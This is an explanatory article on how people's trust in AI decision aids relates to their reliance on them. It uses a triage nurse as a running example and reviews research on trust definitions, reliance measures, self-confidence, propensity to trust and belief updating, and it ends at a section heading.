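# Trust in AI and reliance on it: how perceived trustworthiness, propensity to trust, cost and risk shape AI-assisted decisions

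## What do trust, trustworthiness, propensity to trust and reliance mean?

Trust in artificial intelligence is an attitude, the expectation that an AI system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Both matter when people make decisions with advice from an AI, as they do in hospitals, banks and courts. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), organisational psychology and human-computer interaction have studied for decades how closely trust and reliance are related.

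*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, begins with autopilots and process controllers, which people sometimes relied on too much and sometimes too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. These actions alone don't show how much the sailors or mill workers trusted the systems, since people may also use or reject a system because they are busy, under orders or sure of their own judgement.

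### A nurse and her AI

In an emergency department, a triage nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency, and an AI can help her. It suggests a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 for each patient, and she enters the level she thinks is right. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, used in three American emergency departments. The system estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts the estimates into a level. Within seconds, the nurse sees that level on her screen, with reasons, and she is free to enter a different one. Suppose a man comes in with an aching jaw. The nurse thinks he is a 3, and the AI suggests a 2.

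The AI's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust for this task, regardless of what the nurse thinks. It varies a good deal between systems that look alike to the nurse. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a comparison from February 2026, measured how often triage decisions for children matched physicians' decisions. ChatGPT 4o matched them for 76.1% of patients, nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Newer models have replaced both AI systems, and the comparison used physicians' judgement rather than what later happened to the children, but the gap between the two systems is large.

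Perceived trustworthiness is the nurse's own judgement of this particular system. Lee and See divide the grounds for this judgement into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). The nurse may have seen the AI catch a case of sepsis last month and may find its reasons clinically sensible, but still suspect that the hospital bought it to move patients through faster. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) names ability, integrity and benevolence as grounds for trust between people. Lee and See match these to performance, process and purpose, respectively.

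Her propensity to trust is the general readiness to trust machines that she had before she encountered the triage system. Mayer and colleagues, writing about people, treat propensity as a stable trait that shapes trust before there is any information about the particular party. The best-known questionnaire for it, by the psychologist Julian Rotter, has items on whether it is better to be cautious with strangers until they have proved themselves. An equivalent questionnaire for machines would not mention the triage system.

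The other two terms are the nurse's trust in this AI and her reliance on it. For the man with the aching jaw, her reliance shows in whether she enters a 2 or a 3. Any of these can be high while another is low. The AI may be excellent even though the nurse thinks it is poor. She may think well of it and still enter a 3 because she has examined the man and the AI has not. Or she may doubt it but enter a 2 because overriding it means filling in a form. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness.

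### Attitude, intention and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will further a person's goals when that person is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome. Trust would hardly matter if the nurse could check every suggestion without time or effort, or if a wrong answer had no consequences. Mayer and colleagues emphasize vulnerability more, defining trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other party.

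The definitions sound alike, but they pick out different points on the way from thought to action. Lee and See borrow a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the nurse's case:

- belief: "it has been right about chest pain all month";
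- attitude: she expects it to help her sort patients well;
- intention: she means to go along with it this evening unless something looks odd;
- behaviour: she enters a 2.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas a willingness to be vulnerable is closer to an intention. They separate attitude, intention and behaviour because workload and self-confidence (a person's belief that she can do the task without the system) also affect what she does. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Anyone who calls the behaviour itself "trust" will mistake the effects of workload and self-confidence for effects of trust.

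Mayer and colleagues draw the line between willingness and action. They argue that the attitude itself carries no risk, and that risk comes only with the action, which they call "risk taking in relationship". The two accounts therefore define trust differently, but they agree that following the advice is not trust. Other definitions do include behaviour. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) cites an older one, on which a pilot's trust is the extent to which he both believes the automation will work and behaves as if it will. Because this definition makes behaviour part of trust, it can't be used to ask whether trust leads to reliance. The term "demonstrated trust", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) finds in use for behaviour such as agreeing with an AI, creates a similar problem.

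Researchers also disagree about whether a machine can be trusted at all. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition to apply to a party whom the truster sees as acting with volition. They say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Eckhardt and colleagues note that many philosophers likewise think people can rely on an inanimate object but not trust it. However, there is evidence that people respond to computers socially, somewhat as they do to colleagues. Lee and See avoid the problem by using "agent" to mean automation as well as people, which is one reason their definition is easier to apply to AI.

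### Acting on an alarm and leaving things alone

"Reliance" also has a narrower sense, which comes from research on warning systems. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, divided responses to a warning system into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not acting when there is no alarm.

Suppose the nurse's AI also monitors patients in the waiting room and sounds an alarm when their readings get worse. She complies if she gets up when it sounds, and relies if she stays at her desk because it is quiet. Repeated false alarms give her a reason to stop getting up, while one patient collapsing without an alarm gives her a reason to check the room even when the system is quiet. Chancey and Handley (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, point to research suggesting that false alarms and misses work through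 separate processes, which they describe as trust in signals and trust in nonsignals. If so, a single trust score for the whole system may average two different attitudes.

Studies of AI advice mostly use "reliance" broadly, to cover both, and some authors call this "dependence". The distinction still applies, because a suggested level 5 works much like silence, in that the nurse who accepts it leaves the patient in his chair, while a suggested level 1 works like an alarm.

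### Measuring trust

Trust is a state of mind, so researchers measure it by asking people about it. Mayer and colleagues argue that measuring trust requires a survey or a similar method, while risk taking has to be measured as actual behaviour rather than willingness to act. They add that "Do you trust them?" is an incomplete question unless it includes what they would be trusted to do.

A recent trust questionnaire shows how easily these concepts are mixed. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short fictional cases each, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. For every case, the clinicians accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act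 on it, each from 1 ("none at all") to 7 ("completely"). The trust score was the average of the three ratings. In Lee and See's terms, only the first item is about trust. Transparency belongs to perceived trustworthiness, and likelihood of acting is an intention. The ratings were closely correlated, so averaging them is statistically defensible, but a link between this score and behaviour would partly be a link between intention and behaviour.

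### Measuring reliance

Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of reliance on AI. The most common measure, used in 29 of them, was the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. But people can agree with an AI by coincidence. The switch rate, used in 11 studies, deals with this by measuring how often people switch from their own initial answer to the AI's after seeing its advice.

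Say the nurse sorts 100 patients this way. Her first answer matches the AI's for 70 of them, and she leaves those alone. For the other 30 she disagrees at first, and in 12 of these she goes over to the AI's level. Her agreement rate is 82%. Her switch rate after disagreement is 12 out of 30, or 40%. A colleague with the same first answers who never looked at the screen would still have an agreement rate of 70%, with a switch rate of zero. (Some studies divide the switches by all cases, which would make the nurse's figure 12%, so it pays to check what is underneath the fraction.)

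Where answers are quantities, a person can also move part of the way. Twelve of the 71 studies used the weight of advice, which comes from research on advice between people:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the nurse first judges that a patient can safely wait 60 minutes, the AI advises 20, and she settles on 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 60) / (20 − 60) = −10 / −40 = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it in full, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first answer, because the denominator is zero. With yes-or-no answers, every usable case scores either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of disagreements that ended in a switch to the AI's answer.

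Both measures require the nurse to give an answer before she sees the AI's advice. At a real desk, where the suggestion comes up within seconds, she may never form her own answer first. Researchers have not agreed on whether to collect a first answer; 36 of the 71 studies did and 35 did not. Ten studies used survey items on reliance, such as whether participants had relied on the AI's suggestion, so they used self-report for what was supposed to be the behavioural half of the comparison.

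None of these figures depends on whether the AI was right, as Raees and Papangelis point out about agreement and switching, so we need three more terms. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and not when it is wrong, case by case. Choudhury and colleagues could count both errors because they had planted the wrong recommendations themselves. In their small online pilot with invented patients, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected about 16% of the correct ones (13% excluding decisions not recorded in time). Yet they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the correct ones on the seven-point scale. With only a questionnaire, the researchers would have seen the lower trust but not how often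 participants accepted wrong recommendations.

### What a correlation says

Researchers usually report the relation between trust and reliance across many people as a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to +1. An r of +1 means that reliance rises with trust in a perfect straight line, −1 means that it falls in a perfect straight line as trust rises, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation.

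Suppose each of 200 nurses has a trust score and a switch rate, which measures reliance. Subtracting the group's average from each measure and dividing by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from that average) puts both in standard units. The correlation r is then the average, over all the nurses, of the product of the two standardised scores. The best straight-line guess at a nurse's standardised switch rate is r times their standardised trust score, and the average squared error of that guess is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Since a standardised score has a variance of 1, the line accounts for r² of it. This is why people call r² the share of variance explained, but "explained" is meant arithmetically and doesn't imply that trust causes reliance.

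The share of variance a correlation accounts for is its square, so even a respectable r of 0.5 accounts for only 25%. If the nurses' switch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, knowing everyone's trust score reduces the typical prediction error only to about 17 points.

The meaning of a coefficient also depends on which two things it connects. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals who could accept, question or override an AI's suggested triage level. The standardized coefficient between the nurses' attitude to using the system and their intention to keep using it was 0.629. If attitude were the only predictor, this would be a correlation, and attitude would explain about 40% of the variance in intention (0.629 squared); the full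 model, which also includes perceived risk, explained 41.0%. That is a strong link by the standards of survey research, but attitude and intention were measured in the same questionnaire, which can inflate the figure, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often the nurses overrode the AI.

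## How does trust lead a person to rely on an AI system?

Researchers commonly treat reliance as a consequence of trust, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions. The paper adds that reliance also depends on how reliable the system seems, how hard the task is, how confident the person feels and what the situation demands. Three older models are attempts to combine these influences. They differ mainly over what a person weighs trust against and whether the influence runs only one way.

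### Trust and perceived risk

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between people, but their model applies fairly easily to the triage nurse. How much she trusts the AI depends on how trustworthy she thinks it is and on her general propensity to trust. She then compares that trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, and takes the risk of following the AI only if her trust is greater. She might therefore accept the triage level it assigns to a twisted ankle and reject the one it assigns to chest pain an hour later, without trusting it any less.

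The comparison only works if trust and risk are separate. Mayer and colleagues therefore define perceived risk as a person's beliefs about likely gains and losses, leaving out considerations about the particular party she might trust. They object that earlier definitions of risk mixed the two. If the nurse's "risk" already included her doubts about the AI, those doubts would be counted twice, once as low trust and once as high risk. Under their definition, perceived risk includes the chance that the patient is having a heart attack but not the chance that the AI will miss it, which is part of trust.

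The model is hard to test because trust and risk have no common unit. A researcher who sees the nurse follow the AI can always conclude that her trust must have exceeded the risk. It is easier to test the weaker claim that people with the same trust should rely on the AI less as the perceived risk goes up.

### Reliance feeds back into trust

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their model, workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system also affect a person's intention to rely on it. They add that reliance affects trust in turn, because people who use a system see how it performs and may come to trust it more. If they distrust the system and leave it off, they learn little about it and have no reason to change their minds.

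This loop can turn a small difference in trust into a large one. Lee and See describe two operators who start with nearly the same trust in an automatic controller. The first trusts it just enough to switch it on, finds that it works and trusts it more. The second stays with manual control, and his trust may decline. A few weeks later, they might seem to have very different attitudes to machines.

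The strength of the loop depends on how much people can see of a system's behavior without relying on it. Lee and See contrast an aid that highlights possible targets on a display, which users can check even while they ignore it, with automation that runs a pump, which operators can observe only by letting it run the pump. The triage AI falls somewhere between these. The nurse sees its suggestion whether or not she follows it, but she finds out whether it was right only if she later hears what happened to the patient.

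### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review that is also called *Trust in Automation*, covered 127 studies from 101 papers published between 2002 and 2013. They sorted the sources of trust into three layers:

- dispositional trust, which is much the same as propensity to trust;
- situational trust, which varies with the setting (the difficulty of the task, for instance) and with the person's state at the time, including her mood and self-confidence;
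- learned trust, which comes from what she already knows about the system and from her experience while using it.

A nurse's trust in the triage AI might start high because she likes new technology, rise on a night when she is tired and unsure of herself, and fall after she sees it miss a case of sepsis. For Lee and See, self-confidence competes with trust when a person forms an intention to rely on the AI. Hoff and Bashir also count self-confidence among the things that shape trust, so a very confident nurse may trust the AI less as well as need it less.

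Hoff and Bashir also identified four conditions that strengthen the link between trust and behaviour. Two of them, which follow Lee and See, are that the automation is complex and that the situation is new. In both cases the person can't work out what the system will do, so she relies on trust instead.

The third condition is that the person can compare the system's performance with her own. A nurse may think well of the AI but still have little reason to use it if she doesn't know whether it does better than she does. A person can judge how much a system helps without understanding how it works, so this condition doesn't conflict with the one about complexity. A monthly report on how often she and the AI were each right would be enough.

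The fourth condition is that the person is free to decide whether to rely on the AI. If a hospital ordered its nurses to enter the AI's level every time, they would all rely on it equally, whatever they thought of it. Trust would have no relation to reliance, because reliance would not vary.

### Self-confidence and the early control-room studies

The first good evidence on trust and use came from simulated industrial plants, where operators could run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In two such experiments, published by Muir and Moray in 1996, operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators with more trust also monitored the automation less.

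John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to measure operators' trust and their confidence that they could run the plant manually. According to Lee's 2004 review with See, operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. Trust and reliance did not adjust fully and at once to each change in the plant. A time-series equation describing these adjustments accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in the overall patterns of reliance.

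When people compare themselves with the machine, they can misjudge either one. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation was modelled on people's own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves. They also describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who trusted their own knowledge of the streets, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

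### A simple decision rule

Trust alone may not be enough to predict what someone will do. The rule below illustrates why, though it doesn't come from any of these studies. Suppose the nurse is deciding whether to let the AI sort a certain kind of patient or do it herself. Let T be the chance, as she sees it, that the AI is right, and S the chance that she is. Let B be the gain from a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the extra cost of following the AI, such as the time it takes to read its reasons.

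Expected value of following the AI = T × B − (1 − T) × L − c

Expected value of her own judgement = S × B − (1 − S) × L

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (T − S) × (B + L) − c. She does better by following the AI when this is positive, which means when

T − S > c / (B + L)

With B and L both at 100 and c at 20, the right-hand side is 20 / 200, or 0.1. If she gives herself a 0.7 chance of being right, T must exceed 0.8 for following the AI to be the better choice. At T = 0.75, she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is, but she still has good reason not to use it, because following it is worth 30 to her and using her own judgement is worth 40.

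If a colleague gives herself a 0.8 chance and both nurses put the AI at 0.85, the first nurse should follow it and the colleague should not. They trust the AI equally but behave differently, so measuring only their trust would not predict which of them follows it.

The rule also differs from Mayer and colleagues' model in the effect of high stakes. When L rises from 100 to 900, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.02, because avoiding a mistake is worth far more than the time saved. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a larger possible loss would normally raise the perceived risk and so require more trust. The difference comes from the alternative to trusting. Their supervisor can avoid a risk by not giving an employee an important account. The nurse has to assign the patient some level, and her own mistakes do as much harm as the AI's.

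T and S are the nurse's beliefs about how often the AI and she are right, before either has answered. Once they disagree about a patient, they can't both be right, so the probabilities change. Suppose there are only two possible answers, her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, T is 0.75 and S is 0.7. They will disagree on 40% of patients (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7), and in those cases the AI will be right 56.25% of the time and the nurse 43.75%. The gap is 0.125, which is above the threshold of 0.1. She should therefore switch to the AI's answer when they disagree, even though she shouldn't hand it the whole task, because she then bears the cost only in cases where switching might change the outcome.

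T is also narrower than trust. It is a belief about accuracy, whereas trust as Lee and See describe it is an attitude that includes feelings. People also seldom calculate expected values at work.

### Patton's three experiments

The rule fits best where people can turn an aid on or off. Patton (2023) studied this choice in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. In her first experiment, 155 undergraduates managed a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up, while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. The aid displayed "DISPATCH" when it classified a truck as full, and it was right for 13 trucks out of 15. After trying the task with and without the aid, participants chose whether to have it for the next block, once for an easy version of the matching task and once for a hard one.

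Participants who never turned the aid on trusted it least. Those who used it once and those who used it both times trusted it about equally, so beyond a certain point more trust did not go with more use. Self-confidence was highest among those who never used the aid, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it both times. The difference between self-confidence and trust also varied among all three groups.

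On scales from 1 to 10, average self-confidence was about 6.5 and average trust about 5.5. If people simply went with whichever was higher, most should have left the aid off, yet more than half of the participants turned it on. A 6 for trust may not mean the same thing as a 6 for self-confidence. If so, the difference between the two ratings can be used to rank people by how likely they are to use the aid, but not to find the point at which they turn it on.

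In Patton's second experiment, 51 people recruited online steered a ship among 5 to 20 others, one of which was secretly hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted suspicious ships and raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 43%. Use of the aid correlated with trust minus self-confidence at 0.27, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and with trust alone at 0.25. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never turned the aid on.

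People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it than people who did well (r = 0.007). Patton suggests that they may not have realised how much it was helping. After each trial they learned whether their answer was correct, but not whether a mistake was theirs or the aid's. Hoff and Bashir would expect a weak link between trust and reliance in this situation.

Her third experiment used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 other ships, and she analysed data from 86 people. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, which is about 10% of the variance. The correlation was −0.28 for self-confidence alone, or about 8% of the variance, and only 0.12 for trust alone. Taking trust into account therefore improved the prediction only slightly over self-confidence alone.

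The effect of difficulty supports the same conclusion. Participants used the aid 45% of the time with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Between the easiest and the hardest version, average trust (T in the rule) rose only from 3.2 to 3.5, while self-confidence (S) fell from 3.3 to 2.2. When Patton included the number of ships in her statistical model, self-confidence still predicted use, but trust no longer did.

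Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the same idea, which they call the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", with an alarm system that was either better or worse than its users at detecting signals. Patton reports that people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust did not do everything by hand, and that trust, rather than self-confidence, affected reliance. She thinks the type of automation may explain the conflict with her own findings. Wiczorek and Meyer's participants always had an alarm and decided whether to follow it, while hers decided whether to have an aid at all. It seems plausible that self-doubt matters more when people decide whether to seek help, and their opinion of the system matters more once they have its answer, but neither experiment compared the two decisions directly.

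### Does trust cause reliance, or reliance trust?

Patton's results also don't show whether the higher trust among participants who turned the aid on was a cause or a result of using it. In all three experiments, she asked about trust after participants had made their choices, partly to avoid prompting them to think about it beforehand. By then, those who had turned the aid on had also spent more time working with it, which could have raised their trust.

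The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed in 1989 that depending on automation raises trust in it because, as Patton summarises his view, people want to trust the things they depend on. In the feedback loop in Lee and See's model, reliance instead affects trust by giving people information, so those who have to use a poor aid should come to trust it less. If Sheridan is right, needing the aid should push their trust up even when it performs badly.

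To test this, an experimenter would have to control who relies on the aid instead of letting people choose. She could randomly assign half the participants to use the aid and half to work by hand, and show both groups the aid's answers and how they turned out. If the participants who used the aid still trusted it more, information couldn't explain the difference, and the result would support Sheridan's account. If the difference appeared only when the group working by hand couldn't see the aid's answers, Lee and See's explanation would be enough.

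To test whether trust affects reliance, a study has to change trust while keeping the system, the task and the costs the same. Hearsay can do this. Lee and See mention a study in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, and gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slowdown. The warnings were the same, so the change must have come from what people believed about them. Making the aid more accurate wouldn't isolate the effect of trust, because accuracy can raise trust and reliance separately. Measuring trust before reliance isn't enough either. *The Relationship Between Trust and Use Choice in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) had people rate a robot and then choose between it and a human agent. The choice couldn't have produced the earlier ratings, but something else, such as a liking for robots, could have influenced both.

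*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) tried to shape participants' trust through early experience. Some participants first watched ten videos in which an automated car succeeded every time, which led them to overtrust it, while others had a start that led them to undertrust it. The overtrusting group then agreed with the car's decisions more often at every level of accuracy tested, as one would expect if trust leads to reliance. However, participants' ratings of their own trust changed with the car's current performance, but their agreement with its decisions did not. If the trust they reported had determined their behaviour, the two should have changed together. The good start made people rely on the car more, but it may have done so through a habit or a first impression that the trust questions did not measure.

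## What shapes trust more, the system's apparent qualities or the person's disposition?

Two nurses can see the same suggestions from a triage AI and trust it to very different degrees. They may have noticed different things about it, or one may have been more inclined to trust machines before she used it. The distinction between these causes matters because a hospital can show its nurses how well the system performs but can't do much to change their dispositions.

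### How people judge a system from cues

Nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, compare judging it to judging a stranger's personality. We notice that someone wears colourful clothes and talks a lot, and conclude that he is an extravert. With an AI, the evidence might be a published accuracy figure, an explanation, the maker's logo or a wrong answer last week. They call these pieces of evidence cues, and argue that a person's judgement is accurate only if four things go well:

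- Relevance: the cue has to track trustworthiness. The triage AI's error rate for chest pain does, but the look of its screen doesn't.
- Availability: the nurse has to have access to the cue. The hospital may never have released the error rate.
- Detection: she has to notice it. The figure may be behind a link that she has no time to open.
- Utilisation: she has to interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. She may read the error rate but care more about the one case of sepsis she saw the AI miss.

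People often give the wrong weight to evidence about a system. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which laypeople's judgements depended more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale testing, and early errors affected judgements more than later ones. People also tend to trust humanlike systems more, although a designer can make any system humanlike regardless of what it can do.

A nurse can interpret every cue she has sensibly and still misjudge the system if the hospital never gave her a cue she needed. Her judgement is then justified but inaccurate, and more training wouldn't help her.

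Some cues come from other people, such as a certificate, a manager's speech or a colleague's recommendation. These save time, but they reflect someone else's standards. A certifier concerned mainly with privacy might approve a system that a nurse would reject for missing heart attacks. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues studied how people judged a medical agent built on a language model, and found that third-party involvement in developing and testing the agent was crucial to their judgements. Participants also judged the agent differently because they compared it with different benchmarks.

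Even a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on who is using it. An AI that is right 85% of the time may be trustworthy enough for a novice but not for an expert who does better alone. Similarly, if a skin-cancer detector is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, and two patients, one with light skin and one with dark, both want at least 90% accuracy, it meets that standard only for the patient with light skin, whatever either of them believes about it.

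Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory propose a similar sequence in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025). The user interprets the machine's cues and forms a view of its performance, process and purpose. They mainly add that this interpretation can draw mostly on the machine's output or mostly on what the user already believes. A statistician reading a regression in her own field draws on both, while someone who knows nothing about a new system has only her general beliefs about machines. The researchers also describe novices who trusted an AI's numerical output simply because it was numerical, which shows that a judgement can come mostly from the user even when it responds to a real cue.

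Both papers are theoretical and report no new experiments. They agree that perceived trustworthiness never simply reflects the system itself, so the system's apparent qualities and the person's disposition are harder to separate than they seem.

### Can a machine have integrity or benevolence?

Lee and See match a person's ability with a machine's performance, which is easy to accept because both concern whether the other party can do the job. Their matches of integrity with process and benevolence with purpose are harder to accept. Mayer and colleagues define integrity as keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence as wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Lee and See's "process" concerns whether the algorithms suit the situation, and an algorithm can do that without having principles.

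"Purpose" is the most difficult. Lee and See connect it with a positive orientation towards the user, which is close to benevolence. The Air Force researchers use it more to mean whether people are using the system for what it was built to do. By that standard, an image classifier trained on cats and dogs has a purpose problem when someone shows it a squirrel, even though nobody's goodwill is in question. Two questionnaires could therefore both include a "purpose" score but measure quite different things.

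One objection to applying integrity and benevolence to AI is that software has no values or kindness of its own, so people who rate an AI's benevolence may be rating its developers or the organisation that uses it. Singh and Mayer keep the concepts but apply them more widely, arguing that nobody can judge an AI's trustworthiness in isolation from the organisations around it. This seems right for the nurse who suspects that the hospital bought the AI to move patients through faster. Her suspicion is about the hospital, but it is a good reason to doubt the AI's suggestions if someone has tuned them to keep the queue short. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) also keeps all three qualities, as the model's ability, "intention benevolence" and "process integrity".

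Another reply is that people attribute intentions to machines whether or not the machines have any. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) review evidence that people apply social norms and stereotypes to computers, for instance when a computer has a male or female voice. They accept that AI has no emotions and can't be held accountable, but argue that people still perceive it much as they perceive one another. They also note that early theories of trust in automation focused mainly on performance, and that inferred intentions and ethics became more prominent as AI advanced.

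These positions conflict less than they appear to, because people can perceive benevolence in a system that has none. A questionnaire about perceived benevolence can therefore predict trust. Researchers run into difficulty when they ask whether that trust is deserved, because the system has no actual benevolence to compare with the perception.

Whether people judge AI as they judge each other may also depend on where they live. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, tested two theories in China and the United States. The first is that people treat computers as social actors. The second, the "unique agent hypothesis", is that people think about humans and machines in separate ways. In both countries, participants trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant ones. Zhang and colleagues think it likely that the Chinese participants judged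 AI with a physical body, such as a robot, as they judge people, while the Americans treated AI largely as a tool whether or not it had a body.

### Propensity to trust and the perfect automation schema

Mayer and colleagues described propensity to trust as a stable trait, but the Air Force researchers treat propensity to trust machines as a general belief that people learn from experience. The difference matters because a belief should change in response to new evidence.

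*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) gives some reason to think that a person's disposition to trust machines does change. Participants rated their agreement with six statements about their tendency to trust machines, first at the start and then after using each of two AI planners. One planner was a conventional solver whose plans were always correct, and the other was a language model whose plans were correct half the time. Ratings for four of the six statements differed significantly across the three occasions. Participants agreed more with two statements after using the solver than at the start, and less with three statements after using the language model than after using the solver.

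If researchers measure propensity after people have used a system, the score will partly reflect their experience with that system, and so will correlate too strongly with trust. It is safer to measure propensity before people have seen the system.

The perfect automation schema is a related set of beliefs with two parts. High expectations is the belief that machines should perform well, and it overlaps strongly with propensity. All-or-none thinking is the belief that people should abandon a machine if it makes an error. Two nurses with equally high expectations would start out with similar trust in the triage AI, and a propensity score wouldn't distinguish them. But if the AI then misjudged one patient, the nurse who was also an all-or-none thinker would lose far more of that trust.

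Propensity could lead to trust in at least two ways. Schlicker and colleagues think of it as setting a threshold. Suppose a nurse is satisfied with the AI on 50% of what matters to her, dissatisfied on 20% and unsure about 30%. She will trust it if her threshold is 40% satisfied, but a colleague with the same opinion of the AI and a threshold of 60% will not.

The Air Force researchers suggest that people can use their propensity to trust as information when they have little else to go on. On this view, a nurse who generally trusts machines would fill in the uncertain 30% favourably and so think better of the AI than her colleague does. If propensity instead sets a threshold, people with the same opinion of a system should still differ in how much they trust it. If it fills in gaps, most of the difference in trust should disappear once we take their opinions into account.

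### Does disposition fade with experience?

If people rely on their propensity to trust when they lack information about a system, its influence should shrink as they get to know the system. The Air Force researchers include this among their formal propositions. *Trusting Robocop* cites research on trust between people in which propensity mattered most when people had little other information, and a study of automation in which dispositional trust was related to trust particularly early in the interaction.

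Fewer studies follow the same people over time. In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) had a humanoid household robot approach participants twice. They measured propensity to trust automation, anxiety, and trust in the robot before and during the interaction. The results supported treating these forms of trust as distinct but connected. Anxiety accounted for part of the link between propensity and initial trust, which fits the idea that people who distrust machines feel more nervous when they meet one and treat that nervousness as information about the machine. But two encounters can't show much about how trust changes over months of use.

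*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is a better test of how fast expectations change. In the study, 240 people each completed 30 trials with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. Before getting feedback on a task, participants estimated how accurate the AI would be. Those with a greater propensity to trust automation started with higher estimates. As participants saw the AI's results, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, requires.

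Updating at half speed can preserve an initial difference for a surprisingly long time. Suppose one nurse expects the triage AI to be right for 90% of patients and another expects 70%, and each holds her expectation as firmly as if she had already seen 10 patients. Under Bayes' rule, after n more patients,

expected accuracy = (10 × first expectation + number of correct suggestions) / (10 + n)

Both nurses see the same patients, so the number of correct suggestions doesn't affect the gap between their expectations. The gap starts at 20 points and is 20 × 10 / (10 + n) after n patients, so it falls to 5 points after 30 patients. If each nurse adjusts her expectation only half as far after every patient, the gap is still about 10 points after 30 patients and takes about 150 patients to fall to 5. These numbers are invented, but they show that disposition can fade and still matter for most of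 a nurse's first weeks with a system. We also assumed that each nurse finds out whether each suggestion was right, but she often won't in an emergency department.

Experience with one task also affected expectations about the next. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks had different accuracies. Someone using an AI for a new task may therefore be influenced by both their general attitude to machines and their memory of how that AI performed on earlier tasks. A questionnaire on general propensity to trust would measure only part of this.

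Propensity to trust may not predict behaviour, however. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies that found it did not predict reliance on AI.

### What the meta-analyses found

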